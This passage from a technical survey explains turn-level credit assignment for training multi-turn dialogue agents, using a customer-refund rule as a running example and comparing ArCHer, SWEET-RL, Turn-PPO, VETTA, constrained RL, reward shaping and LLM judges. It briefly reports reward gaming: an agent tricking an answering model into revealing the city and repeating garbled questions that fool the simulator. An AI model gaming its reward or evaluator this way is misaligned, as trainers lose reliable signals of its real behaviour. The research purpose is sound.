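ArCHer's two levels solve different problems. If each token counts as an action, a dialogue has thousands of steps, and TD learning must propagate the signal from a violation back through all of them. Treating each utterance as an action leaves few steps, but a method that looks for the best action then faces an enormous number of possible texts. ArCHer's upper process treats the conversation so far as the state and a complete utterance as the action. A lower process runs within each utterance, with every token as an action and one reward when the utterance ends. An utterance is the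 same as a turn if the agent makes no tool calls. In a web task, each command to the website is a separate utterance.

Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent holds new dialogues, and the program stores every utterance in a replay buffer together with those from earlier rounds. Each record contains the state s, the utterance a, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. A Q-model learns to predict the return after a particular utterance by minimizing $\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar V(s')\big)^2$ over the stored records.
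3. A V-model learns the average return from a state. The program takes s from the buffer but samples a fresh utterance a from the current agent, then minimizes $\big(V(s)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2$.
4. The bars in these formulas mark delayed copies of the two models, called target networks. After each critic update, the program moves their parameters a small fraction of the way toward the current ones. Without this delay, the critic would chase targets that shift with every update.
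5. The agent, or actor, writes new utterances from stored states. Each one earns Q(s, a) − V(s) as its reward, and REINFORCE applies that advantage to all its tokens.

In the refund example, Q is −0.5 for a hedge and V is −0.26 at the start, so every hedge gets an advantage of −0.24, as in the first row of the table. The last step doesn't require a simulated customer, because the critic can score a newly written hedge before anyone replies to it.

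Drawing fresh utterances in step 3 makes old dialogues usable. The Q-model still learns from a stored refund that refunds carry a penalty of 1. The V-model then estimates how often the current agent would issue a refund at that point, which may be far less often than the agent did when the program stored the dialogue. When Zhou and colleagues replaced TD learning with Monte Carlo regression, the agent learned faster at first but then failed to improve reliably. They attribute this failure to the mix of old policies in the buffer, even though they had limited the buffer to data from the latest three policies.

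The program trains two copies of each model and uses the lower predictions, because Q-learning tends to overestimate returns. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared error of the estimated advantages. This bound is γ√L times smaller for an utterance-level critic than for a token-level one, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With γ = 0.95 and 64 tokens, the factor is 7.6, but this is a ratio of worst cases, and the actual errors may differ by another factor.

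### ArCHer's tests and the hundredfold claim

Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on five tasks. In Detective Game, a text adventure, the agent types commands to solve a murder. In Twenty Questions, it has to identify one of 157 household objects, and an easier version uses 10. In Guess My City, it has to identify one of 100 cities, and the answers to its questions are free-form. In WebShop, it uses a simulated shopping site to find and buy a product that matches a description.

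The agent was a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters. The main baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy change. PPO normally uses a critic, and here the critic scored tokens. The other baselines were imitation of the best 10 percent of recent dialogues and CHAI, which picks the best of five utterances generated by a fixed model. ArCHer ended with the best performance on every task except Detective Game, where it matched the best baseline. On WebShop, it also beat a carefully prompted GPT-3.5.

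The claim that ArCHer is roughly 100 times as sample-efficient as PPO comes from Twenty Questions. The agent loses a point for each question that fails to identify the object, so scores range from −20 to 0. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to average just above −17, and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. This compares them at only one point on one task's learning curve, and the score there is low, since plain imitation of recorded games averaged −16.8 in the paper's offline tests. PPO also had to discard its data after each update, while ArCHer reused old games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of assigning credit by turn. The result dates from early 2024 and used a very small model, although a version with a 7-billion-parameter model learned the 10-object task even faster.

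None of the five tasks has a user who tries to persuade the agent to break an operator rule. The closest is Guess My City, where the rule applies to the language model that answers the agent's questions, which must not name the city. The agent learned to trick that model into naming it, so Zhou and colleagues added a filter that replaced any answer containing the city's name with a refusal. They suggest customer service as a possible use, with customer satisfaction as the reward, but don't test it.

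### SWEET-RL and the customer's private instruction

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic information that the agent doesn't have. The agent works with a simulated colleague who wants a piece of software or a web page. In the programming task, the agent starts with a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask about details and deliver the code. The simulated colleague answers from a reference solution hidden from the agent. Ten hidden tests then determine whether the code succeeds.

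The critic receives the reference solution as well as the conversation. It learns advantages directly from pairs of dialogues on the same task, without a separate value model. Training pushes the sum of its turn scores higher for the better dialogue in each pair than for the worse one. A turn's score is how much more probability the trained critic assigns to each token than a frozen copy of the original model does, averaged over the turn's tokens. After the critic is trained, the agent generates 16 candidate replies for each turn. The program picks one at random from the higher-scoring half and one from the lower-scoring half, then trains the agent to prefer the higher-scoring reply.

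After training with SWEET-RL, Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.4 percent of the programming tasks, up from 22.4 percent before training and equal to GPT-4o's result. Training on whole-dialogue preferences without a critic reached 34.4 percent. When the critic did not receive the reference solution, success fell to 31.2 percent, which was worse than using no critic. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the critic's token probabilities with a newly added numerical output, success was 36.2 percent. The trained agents all learned from stored dialogues, and with only 3,000 dialogues, SWEET-RL did worse than the method without a critic.

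Pairwise training compares only the total scores of dialogues, so it leaves some doubt about how much blame a hedge should get. In the refund example, advantages of −0.24 for the hedge and −0.5 for the refund fit the pairs perfectly, but so would a score of 0 for every hedge and −1 for every refund, which amounts to a local penalty. Computing the scores from token probabilities favours the first solution. Probabilities at a turn add up to 1, so lowering the score of a refund raises that of a refusal. Refunds are common after a hedge, so a refusal gets a larger bonus there than after an early firm refusal. The hedge must therefore score lower than the early firm refusal if a rule-keeping dialogue containing one is to have the same total as a rule-keeping dialogue containing the other. This argument is only approximate because the scores are averaged over tokens.

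A customer-service critic could receive the simulated customer's private instruction in the same way. Suppose half the customers are told to keep pressing and half to accept a refusal. After a hedge, the agent gives the refund to 90 percent of the persistent customers and 10 percent of the easygoing ones. After a firm refusal, it gives the refund to 20 percent and 0 percent, respectively. The overall rates are still 50 percent after a hedge and 10 percent after a refusal. A critic without the instruction gives every hedge −0.24, while a critic with it gives −0.42 if the customer is persistent and −0.06 if the customer is easygoing.

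The average is still −0.24, and the agent can't tell the customers apart when it hedges, so its average update doesn't change. But the critic can predict outcomes more accurately. After a hedge, they vary around its better-informed prediction with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The critic could also use the instruction to identify missed opportunities, for example that the owner of the coffee grinder would have accepted a free repair in turn 1. The benefit would probably be smaller than in SWEET-RL, where the hidden solution determines what counts as success, because the customer-service agent can already read in its rules that it must refuse the refund.

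Zhang proves that hidden information can make even the sign of an action's credit impossible to determine from transcripts, which is worse than adding noise. This can happen when the hidden information influenced both the action and the result. In simulated training, the private instruction can influence the agent only through messages that the critic also receives, so this problem should not arise. It could arise with recorded conversations in which human staff chose to hedge because of something in the customer's file.

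### Turn-PPO and VETTA

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the turn-level critic. It keeps standard PPO but treats each turn as a single action. The critic makes one prediction just before each reply, GAE uses these predictions to compute one advantage per turn, and the limit on policy changes applies to the whole reply. On WebShop, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged a reward of 0.75 with Turn-PPO, 0.73 with token-level PPO and 0.72 with GRPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.74 with Turn-PPO and 2.90 with token-level PPO, while GRPO training collapsed.

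PPO with a critic also avoids GRPO's problem with groups of identical scores, because it compares each dialogue with a prediction rather than with other attempts at the same task. In one comparison of settings by Li and colleagues, 32 dialogues covered 32 different tasks with PPO but only two with GRPO. However, the critic's learning rate had to be roughly 5 to 10 times the agent's, and small changes could make training fail. Li and colleagues recommend λ = 0.9, at which a hedge followed by a refusal still earns positive credit in the refund example.

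Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, added credit within the turn. VETTA's critic has two outputs, one that predicts the return before each reply and one that predicts it before each token. For token j of turn k, the combined advantage is

$$A_{k,j}=A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j}-\overline{A}^{\text{token}}_k\right)$$

where the last term is the average token advantage in that turn. Subtracting it means that the token part only redistributes credit among the words, while the turn part sets the overall level. For a reply such as "I'm sorry to hear that. Let me see what I can do", the method could in principle discourage the hedge more than the apology.

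With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA completed 95.5 percent of the household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark and 76.0 percent of the WebShop tasks. The best competing results were 94.3 percent, from Turn-PPO, and 75.2 percent, from a method without a critic. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VETTA's lead was larger, at 5.8 and 6.4 percentage points. In a WebShop test with the smaller model, adding the turn and token advantages without subtracting the average cut success from 72.8 to 55.0 percent. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the critic's 28 layers, which reduced its computing time by about 90 percent and raised success rates. Their error bars come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

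VETTA was also tested on Sokoban and a set of simulated science experiments. None of the three newer methods was tested on a task where a user wants something the agent must refuse, and none of the papers lists ArCHer among its trained baselines. Their results give good reason to expect that turn-level critics help agents finish long tasks, but only theory so far supports the claim that they help agents follow rules under pressure.

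### Rare violations and simulated customers

A critic learns about hedges only to the extent that this improves its predictions. At the starting rates in the refund example, accounting for the hedge reduces the critic's squared prediction error by 20 percent. If training divides both concession rates by 13, so that violations fall from 26 to 2 percent, the reduction is only about 1 percent. A critic that ignores hedges would then predict almost as accurately as one that scores them correctly. Ignoring hedges, unlike random error, would leave them with no penalty.

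Replay can help by keeping early violations in the training data, so the critic keeps assigning low values to refunds. A more direct safeguard is to check the critic's scores against actual continuations, since Zhang advises treating them as proxies until someone has done so. The trainer can restart some dialogues just after a hedge, let the current agent finish each one many times, and compare the violation rate with the critic's prediction.

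A critic can be accurate about the simulated customer but wrong about real ones. If the simulated customer gives up as readily after a hedge as after a firm refusal, the hedge gets no blame, even if real customers would respond differently. The agent can also discover replies that work only on the simulator. In one Guess My City dialogue from the end of training, the agent asked whether the city was London, and the other model answered no. When the agent garbled the same question, the model answered "Yes, my city is from London", and the agent kept repeating the garbled version. A critic trained on such dialogues could learn to rate gibberish highly. In a refund dialogue, the equivalent would be an odd phrase that makes the simulated customer end the conversation.

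### When the agent hedges but holds firm

Once the agent reliably refuses after hedging, an exact critic gives the hedge an advantage of zero, just as a whole-dialogue reward does on average. This value is correct, because the hedge doesn't change the expected reward under the current policy. The hedge makes the customer wait longer and may lead them to expect a refund, but the reward doesn't penalize either effect, so even an exact critic can't account for them.

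A trainer who wants to remove hedging needs to know how much of it will disappear before the blame for it does. We can follow the refund example through training by giving each of its three probabilities its own parameter and applying the exact average updates. By the time violations have fallen from 26 to 2 percent, hedging has fallen from 40 to about 9 percent, whereas a local penalty would have left hedging at 40 percent.

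The result is different if the agent starts out hedging in 80 percent of dialogues, with the same concession rates as before. It then gets most of its training in refusing after a hedge and little in holding to an early firm refusal. When the overall violation rate reaches about 6 percent, the agent is equally likely to concede after either opening, and it still hedges about 72 percent of the time. From then on, it is slightly less likely to concede after a hedge, so training begins to encourage hedging. Training with a whole-dialogue reward follows the same path on average.

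These figures come from a model with only two decisions, but they show that an outcome-based critic isn't guaranteed to remove hedges. The remaining hedges also matter for safety if the agent's firmness depends on its training partner. When a real customer presses harder than the simulated ones did, an agent that has hedged may again be more likely to concede. The critic can't detect this risk because its predictions cover only the customers it was trained on.

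Freezing the critic is one way to preserve the blame on a hedge. SWEET-RL trains its critic once on stored dialogues and does not update it while the agent learns, so a hedge keeps the score it got when it still led to violations. Someone who trains an agent this way is choosing to penalize hedging for its past effects, even in dialogues where it no longer lowers the reward.

### A separate limit on violations

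So far the reward has counted only violations. If it also includes customer satisfaction, a higher rating can offset the penalty for a violation. Suppose a prohibited refund raises the customer's rating by 1.5 points and the penalty is 1 point. The agent gains half a point by breaking the rule, and a perfect critic would estimate that gain correctly.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two quantities apart. It maximizes the expected reward J_R, here the rating, while keeping the expected cost J_C, here the violation rate, at or below a limit d. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of solving such a problem, which in our notation is

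$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\big[J_R(\pi)-\mu\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big]$$

The multiplier μ is the penalty for a violation. Training alternates between improving the agent under the current penalty and adjusting the penalty, which tends to rise while violations exceed the limit and fall when they are below it. In the example, if the agent keeps issuing refunds, the penalty rises above 1.5 and refunds no longer increase the agent's net reward.

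*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this idea to language models, with one learned model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. In dialogue training, the cost needs its own turn-level critic. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a standard version, PPO-Lagrangian, that learns separate value functions for reward and cost. A turn's combined advantage is its rating advantage minus μ times its cost advantage. If a hedge raises the expected rating by 0.05 and the chance of a violation by 0.24, each relative to the agent's average, then with μ = 1.5 its combined advantage is 0.05 − 1.5 × 0.24 = −0.31. When μ changes, the trainer can recalculate this figure without retraining either critic, which would not be possible with a single critic for the combined reward.

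The limit d applies to an average over dialogues, so at 1 percent the agent may still break the rule in one dialogue out of a hundred. It gains most by doing so where a refund improves the rating most, which may well be with the angriest and most persistent customers. Setting d to zero removes this allowance, but the penalty weight can then only rise, since the violation rate can't fall below zero. The method also doesn't guarantee that the trained agent meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) advises checking the trained policy against its limits separately when the conditions for an exact solution fail.

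*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses a stricter alternative, in which the agent receives the reward only if the whole episode stays within the constraint's limit. With a limit of zero violations, no rating could make up for a breach. But if a customer who doesn't get her refund leaves a rating of 0, the agent scores 0 whether it keeps the rule or breaks it. Compliance would therefore need its own guaranteed reward.

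A cost critic for violations also stops penalizing hedges once the agent holds firm. In the example, the hedge's cost advantage then falls to zero but its rating advantage stays at 0.05, so training would encourage the agent to hedge.

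## Penalizing the hedge directly

To discourage a hedge that no longer leads to violations, the trainer has to penalize the hedge itself. A judge, usually a second language model, reads each turn and uses a written rubric to decide whether the agent has hedged. Its decision doesn't depend on how the dialogue ends, so the penalty still applies after the violations have stopped. The method works only if the judge can tell hedges from harmless replies that resemble them.

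### What counts as a hedge

A usable rubric has to separate at least five kinds of reply.

| What the agent does | Example | Hedge? |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that the rule may bend | "Let me see what I can do", after seeing that the 14 days are over | Yes |
| Admits honest uncertainty about the rule | "I need to check whether the warranty covers the motor" | No |
| Offers a permitted alternative | "I can't refund it, but I can arrange a free repair" | No |
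| Shows sympathy | "I'm sorry it broke while you were away" | No |
| Changes course because of a relevant fact | "You're right, we cancelled that flight, so I can cancel your booking" | No |

"Let me see what I can do" belongs in the first or second row, depending on what the agent knows. Before the agent looks up the order, the sentence can be honest. In turn 2 of the grinder dialogue, the agent has already seen the date and, under the rule, has nothing left to find out. The judge therefore needs to see the operator rules and the tool results as well as the sentence.

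It also needs information about which facts the rules treat as relevant. Under the airline's rules, a cancelled flight justifies a refund, but years of loyalty or a threatened bad review do not. An agent that confirms the cancellation and reverses its refusal is therefore following the rules. Some dialogue benchmarks distinguish between warranted and unwarranted yielding in their scoring.

Whoever writes the rubric must decide other cases explicitly. In turn 3, the agent asks which card the customer paid with, which suggests a refund without mentioning one. Turn 2 contains an apology and a hedge, so a penalty on the whole turn would discourage both. If the judge marks the offending sentence, the trainer can apply the penalty only to that sentence's tokens.

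*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic tool whose format suits such a rubric. Each check has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which the turn must satisfy. For the grinder, the guard could be "the order is more than 14 days old and the customer has asked for a refund", and the assertion could be "the reply does not suggest that a refund is possible". A program can test the guard against the order record, but a language model has to test the assertion. The tool also has a yes/no checklist for nine categories of failure, such as invalid tool calls and misread tool output. None of these categories is designed for a sentence that breaks no rule, so the trainer would have to write an entry for it.

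*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) guards against invented errors by discarding a flag unless the judge quotes both the faulty words and the text they conflict with. A judge could quote "Let me see what I can do" and the no-exceptions rule, but it would still have to infer that they conflict.

### A penalty the agent can earn back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a trainer can add without changing which policy is best. They assign each state a number, its potential Φ, and reward the agent for the change in potential from one state to the next:

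$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Without a discount, the extra rewards in a dialogue add up to the last potential minus the first, just as a critic's changes in prediction do. If the potential is zero when the dialogue ends, the total is −Φ(s₁), which the agent can't influence. Every policy's average return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Similarly, the action-value of every possible reply at a given turn changes by −Φ(s), so the best reply also stays the best.

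For the refund example, we can set the potential to minus the estimated risk of a violation. The potential is then −0.26 at the start, −0.5 after a hedge and −0.1 after an early firm refusal.

| Dialogue | Extra reward, early turn | Extra reward, last turn | Violation penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, then refund | −0.24 | +0.50 | −1 | −0.74 |
| Hedge, then refusal | −0.24 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.26 |
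| Firm refusal, then refund | +0.16 | +0.10 | −1 | −0.74 |
| Firm refusal, then refusal | +0.16 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.26 |

The hedge reduces the reward by 0.24. A later refusal adds 0.5, which cancels that penalty and provides the 0.26 that every dialogue receives. An agent that never concedes therefore ends with the same total whether it hedges or not.

According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the estimate used as the potential can be wrong, and can even change during training, without changing which policy is best. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the result to potentials that depend on the whole history, as the risk in a dialogue does.

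But the potential must be zero at the end of the dialogue. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before, and no step follows the last state to subtract its potential. If the customer leaves right after the agent's early turn and the program doesn't reset the potential, the dialogue keeps −0.24 for a hedge or +0.16 for a firm refusal, so the trainer has accidentally added a permanent hedge penalty of 0.4.

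The effect on training depends on how the method uses the extra rewards. They don't affect GRPO with whole-dialogue scores, because every total rises by 0.26 and subtracting the group average removes the increase. A method that adds up later rewards still gives a hedge +0.26 if the agent goes on to refuse. Only a method that gives each turn its own extra reward and no others penalizes the hedge by 0.24 in every dialogue, as an exact critic would. But this method doesn't maximize the total, so the guarantee no longer applies, and a wrong risk estimate can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

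*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn of a search agent by the change in an estimated value. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how probable the correct answer has become, and the change is the agent's reward. Redundant searches therefore can't increase the total. But a search often helps only when the agent opens a page later, so *TRACE* averages each turn's reward with those of the next few turns, and this property no longer holds exactly. Here, averaging over two equally weighted turns would reward a hedge followed immediately by a refusal, because the hedge would receive (−0.24 + 0.5)/2, or +0.13.

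### A penalty the agent can't earn back

A flat penalty subtracts a fixed amount whenever the judge flags a hedge, whatever happens afterwards. With a penalty of 0.2 per hedge, a dialogue with one hedge and one refusal scores −0.2, while one with two firm refusals scores 0. The best policy is now to refuse without hedging, which is a change the trainer wants and potential-based rewards can't produce.

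The same penalty can also worsen behaviour that was already right. Suppose that one in five passengers who ask the airline for compensation qualifies for it. An agent that offers to check, and does so, handles 95 percent of requests correctly, while an agent that refuses everyone handles 80 percent correctly. If each correct outcome earns 1 point, checking earns 0.15 points more per request on average. But if the judge mistakes 40 percent of the honest offers to check for hedges, and the penalty is 0.5 points, checking loses an average of 0.2 points per request. This exceeds its 0.15-point advantage, so the best policy is to refuse everyone.

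Curt replies benefit in the same way. A judge has less to misread in "No refunds after 14 days" than in a reply with an apology, an explanation and an offer of repair. This matters in practice because badly chosen turn rewards have made agents measurably worse during training on customer-service benchmarks.

The hedge penalty must also be small compared with the violation penalty. At 0.3 per hedge, an agent that hedges four times and then refuses loses 1.2 points, while one that issues the refund at once loses only 1. A firm refusal scores higher than both, but until the agent learns to refuse firmly, the penalties favor conceding sooner. The trainer can prevent this by capping the total hedge penalty in each dialogue below the violation penalty.

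If an agent instead earned 0.1 points for every firm refusal, it could gain by keeping the customer asking. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" to extra rewards that were not differences in potential. In one case, a program rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again.

### Finding the decisive turn in failed transcripts

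The closest evidence on how well judges label turns comes from failure attribution, where a model reads a failed transcript and identifies the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Who&When, their set of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. On the shorter logs, reading everything at once found the right step in 13 to 14 percent of cases, below the 19 percent from random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

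Later methods do better on the same data. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which earlier information each step uses, then has it trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges against a measurement instead of a human label. The researchers restarted a coding agent from many points in its failed runs and counted how often it still succeeded. The table shows these results beside those for customer service.

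| Study | Failed runs | Definition of the decisive step | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 from Who&When | Earliest error whose correction turns failure into success | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | The same | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | The same, with an error planted on purpose | 80.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | 400 from τ²-Bench | Earliest error whose correction turns failure into success | 52.75% |
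| Barke and colleagues | 39 from τ-bench retail | Earliest failure from which the agent does not recover | 42.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | 47 coding runs | Step with the largest measured drop in the chance of success | 7 of 188 answers by four judges |

Much of the rise on Who&When from 14.2 to 52.7 percent comes from the procedure. GLM-5.2, the model behind the higher figure, found only 17.9 percent of the steps when it read the whole log at once. But 126 of the 184 runs have at most 10 steps. *FALAT* (2026) reports that its own method scored 46.0 percent on these short runs and 29.1 percent on the longer ones, which come from a hand-crafted system. On the longer runs, simple text features can match a model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a score based on error messages, repetition and drift from the task picked the right step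 in 17.2 percent of cases, the same rate as a GPT-4o judge.

The 80.3 percent on Who&When Pro calls for even more caution. *ReCast* (2026) describes how that benchmark is built: an error is inserted into a successful run, and the run is kept only if it then fails. This establishes that the error caused the failure, which a human label can't do, but it may also make the error easier to spot. GLM-5.2 already found 69.7 percent of these steps by reading the whole log at once. On the Who&When Pro cases in *RecordRoute* (2026), a rule that always picks the last step is right 49.38 percent of the time. A hedge usually comes well before the end and fits the tone of the conversation, so it may be harder to find.

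The τ²-Bench runs are closer to the refund dialogue. Three people labelled each run and agreed almost perfectly (0.91, where 1 is complete agreement), so vague labels don't explain why models miss nearly half the steps. Qi and colleagues' procedure raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 42.75 percent with a simple prompt to 52.75 percent. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 52.50 percent with the simple prompt alone, so switching models helped almost as much.

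On the τ-bench runs, a judge alone found 29.9 percent of the critical steps. Giving it a list of violated checks, drawn partly from the operator rules, raised this to 42.7 percent, a gain of only about five dialogues out of 39. Barke and colleagues also found cases in other tasks where a genuine violation misled the judge because it was a later symptom of the real fault.

All these labels leave out hedges that the agent later corrects. In 50 failed runs from other benchmarks, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.62 errors per run, only one of them critical. The agent later repaired 62 percent of the rest. If the agent hedges and then refuses, the dialogue may not count as a failure, so a judge trained only to find decisive errors would never learn to flag that hedge.

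The coding experiment gives the strongest reason to distrust judges when they name a step as a cause. At 107 of the 162 steps that the judges named, or 66 percent, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Some of these labels may still be right. The measurement compares a step with the agent's usual behaviour, so if an agent hedges in every dialogue, its chance of success is already low before the hedge and doesn't drop afterwards. The estimates are also rough, because with 16 restarts on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.18, which is enough to hide many drops as large as the 0.24 measured for the hedge.

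Shen and colleagues also gave the judges ten successful runs without telling them that the runs had succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the runs, while a human annotator reported a mistake in only one. Some of the reported mistakes may be real errors that the agent repaired. Even so, a judge that reports mistakes in most successful runs is a poor source of penalties for an agent that mostly follows the rules.

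Detecting a hedge should be easier than finding the cause of a failure, because the judge only has to compare a sentence with what the agent knew. But none of these studies labelled hedges, so a trainer can't tell from their accuracy figures how often a hedge judge would be wrong.

### What mislabelled turns cost

Suppose that 10 percent of turns are hedges, and that the judge catches 70 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other turns. In 1,000 turns, it flags 70 of the 100 hedges and 45 of the 900 other turns. So 45 of its 115 penalties, or about 39 percent, go to turns that are not hedges.

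The share of mistaken penalties grows as the agent learns to hedge less. When only 2 percent of turns are hedges, the same judge flags 14 hedges and 49 turns that are not hedges, so 78 percent of the penalties are mistaken.

If the false alarms are random, training still discourages hedging. On average, a hedge receives 0.7 of the penalty and any other reply receives 0.05. Since this average is the same for every reply without a hedge, the errors add noise but don't favour one such reply over another.

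In practice, false alarms are more likely to fall on replies that resemble hedges. If 100 of the 900 innocent turns express sympathy or honest uncertainty, and all 45 false alarms fall on them, the overall false-alarm rate is still 5 percent. But these 100 replies receive 0.45 of the penalty on average, almost two-thirds as much as a real hedge. Training would then discourage sympathy and honest uncertainty along with hedging, and the agent would become curt.

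One remedy is to penalize a turn only when two judges agree. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 49 of the 100 hedges and about 2 of the 900 innocent turns, so only 4 percent of the penalties would be mistaken. But judges often share their errors. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in 52 of 57 runs, so requiring those two to agree would filter out very few penalties.

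A trainer can measure the problem by having people label a sample of dialogues and counting the false alarms for each rubric row. Annotators for Barke and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to mark the failures in each τ-bench dialogue. At that rate, checking 100 dialogues takes about 33 hours, and the trainer would have to repeat the check as the agent's wording changes.

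## Training experiments on customer-service benchmarks

Some service agents trained on τ-bench tasks with rewards for individual turns completed more tasks than agents trained on outcomes alone, while others performed worse than before training. Three experiments are reported in enough detail to compare. None scored hedges, but each method determines which turns would be penalized for a forbidden refund, so we can work out how it would treat an earlier hedge.

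All three trained Qwen models with GRPO, PPO or a variant, and used another language model to play the customer. A dialogue counted as a success if it ended with the right changes to the database or, in tasks about phone faults, to the customer's phone.

### A model that reads the finished dialogue

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, used GPT-4.1 as a judge to score every turn of a finished dialogue, a method they call TARL (Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning). The judge reads the whole conversation and a list of the correct tool calls. A turn scores 1 if it is sound, 0 if it contains a minor problem that the agent later corrects or a by-product of a larger mistake, and −1 if it contains a major deviation, such as cancelling an order that should stay open. The judge may give −1 only once per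 dialogue. Completing the task adds 10 points to the dialogue's total, and a major deviation subtracts 5. The other turn scores together add at most 5, however long the dialogue is.

In the grinder dialogue, the refund would probably get the −1, and the hedges in turns 2 and 3 might get 0. But with GRPO, Tan and colleagues add up the scores and apply the total to every turn, so the correct refusal in turn 1 receives the same negative advantage as the hedges and the refund.

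The total can still separate hedging dialogues from firm ones. If a four-turn dialogue ends in a refusal but the judge gives two turns 0 for hedging, it scores 12.5, while four firm turns score 15. Training on a GRPO group with no violations would then still discourage hedging, which a plain outcome reward can't do. The judge could also catch a promised refund that never reaches the database, and a four-turn dialogue with that promise would then score at most 8.75. Both effects depend on the judge penalizing hedges and unfulfilled promises, but Tan and colleagues describe major deviations mainly as wrong information and wrong tool calls.

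Qwen3-8B was trained on about 3,000 synthetic retail tasks and tested on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. Before training, the model solved 42.6 percent of the test tasks. Plain GRPO raised this to 51.3 percent, and GRPO with the judge's scores raised it to 53.9 percent, a difference of three tasks. The best result, 57.4 percent, came from using the judge's scores and also mixing mathematics problems into the training to keep the model exploring. The mathematics problems alone gave about the same test results as plain GRPO.

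Tan and colleagues also tried attaching each turn's score to that turn's last token and training with PPO, but the rewards during training fell below those of plain PPO. Applying the total to every token was more stable. This experiment didn't test local penalties, so it isn't evidence against them. With γ and λ both set to 1, each turn's credit included every later reward, so the −5 for a refund would have applied in full to the earlier hedge and been absent only from the turns after the refund. Tan and colleagues suspect that the missing penalty on those later turns, together with the judge's errors, made training unstable.

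In another variant, a second model compared the agent's reasoning with the correct tool calls during the dialogue. When it detected a mistake, it interrupted the agent and made it reason again. These interruptions destabilized training and produced worse results than plain GRPO.

IAPO (Influence-Aware Policy Optimization), a method for multi-turn service agents published in August 2026, retains some information about which turn mattered. According to *Credit assignment methods for multi-turn agents*, an online comparison, a frozen language model marks how the agent's actions depend on one another, including which errors led to others. IAPO uses these links to assign each action a weight, then scales the whole dialogue's advantage by that weight. The weights are positive and bounded, so they can change the size of a turn's credit but not its sign.

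In the simplified refund example, a hedge receives −0.74 if a refund follows and +0.26 if a refusal follows, for an average of −0.24. Suppose the annotating model gave hedges a weight of 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The average would become −0.49, about twice as strong a signal, but a hedge followed by a refusal would still earn positive credit. In a group with identical scores, the credit would be zero and the weights would have no effect. The online comparison covers the methods' design but includes no success rates, so it doesn't show whether the weighting helps in practice.

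### Turn rewards that made the agent worse

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, scored turns with a program that compares each tool call with the reference calls for the task. They used MT-GRPO (Multi-Turn GRPO), a method from *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*. For turn k of dialogue i, with the K turns numbered from 0, it computes

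$$A_{i,k}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}A^{I}_{i,l}+A^{O}_{i}$$

A^I is the turn's reward after subtracting the group's average for that turn position and dividing by the standard deviation. A^O is the outcome of the whole dialogue, normalized the same way. The sum runs from the current turn to the end, so a penalty on a refund affects the credit given to an earlier hedge but not to the turns after the refund.

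The first set of turn rewards seemed reasonable: 1 for a call that matched the reference exactly, 0.3 for one that only looked something up, and 0.1 for any other change to the database. The next table shows the average advantages these rewards produced and the values that Modecrua and colleagues later chose.

| Turn | First reward | Advantage from the turn's own reward | With the outcome added | Revised reward |
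|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference call | 1.0 | +1.22 | +1.22 | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 0.5 to 0.99 | +0.11 | −0.11 | 0.5 or more |
| Lookup only | 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.65 | 0 |
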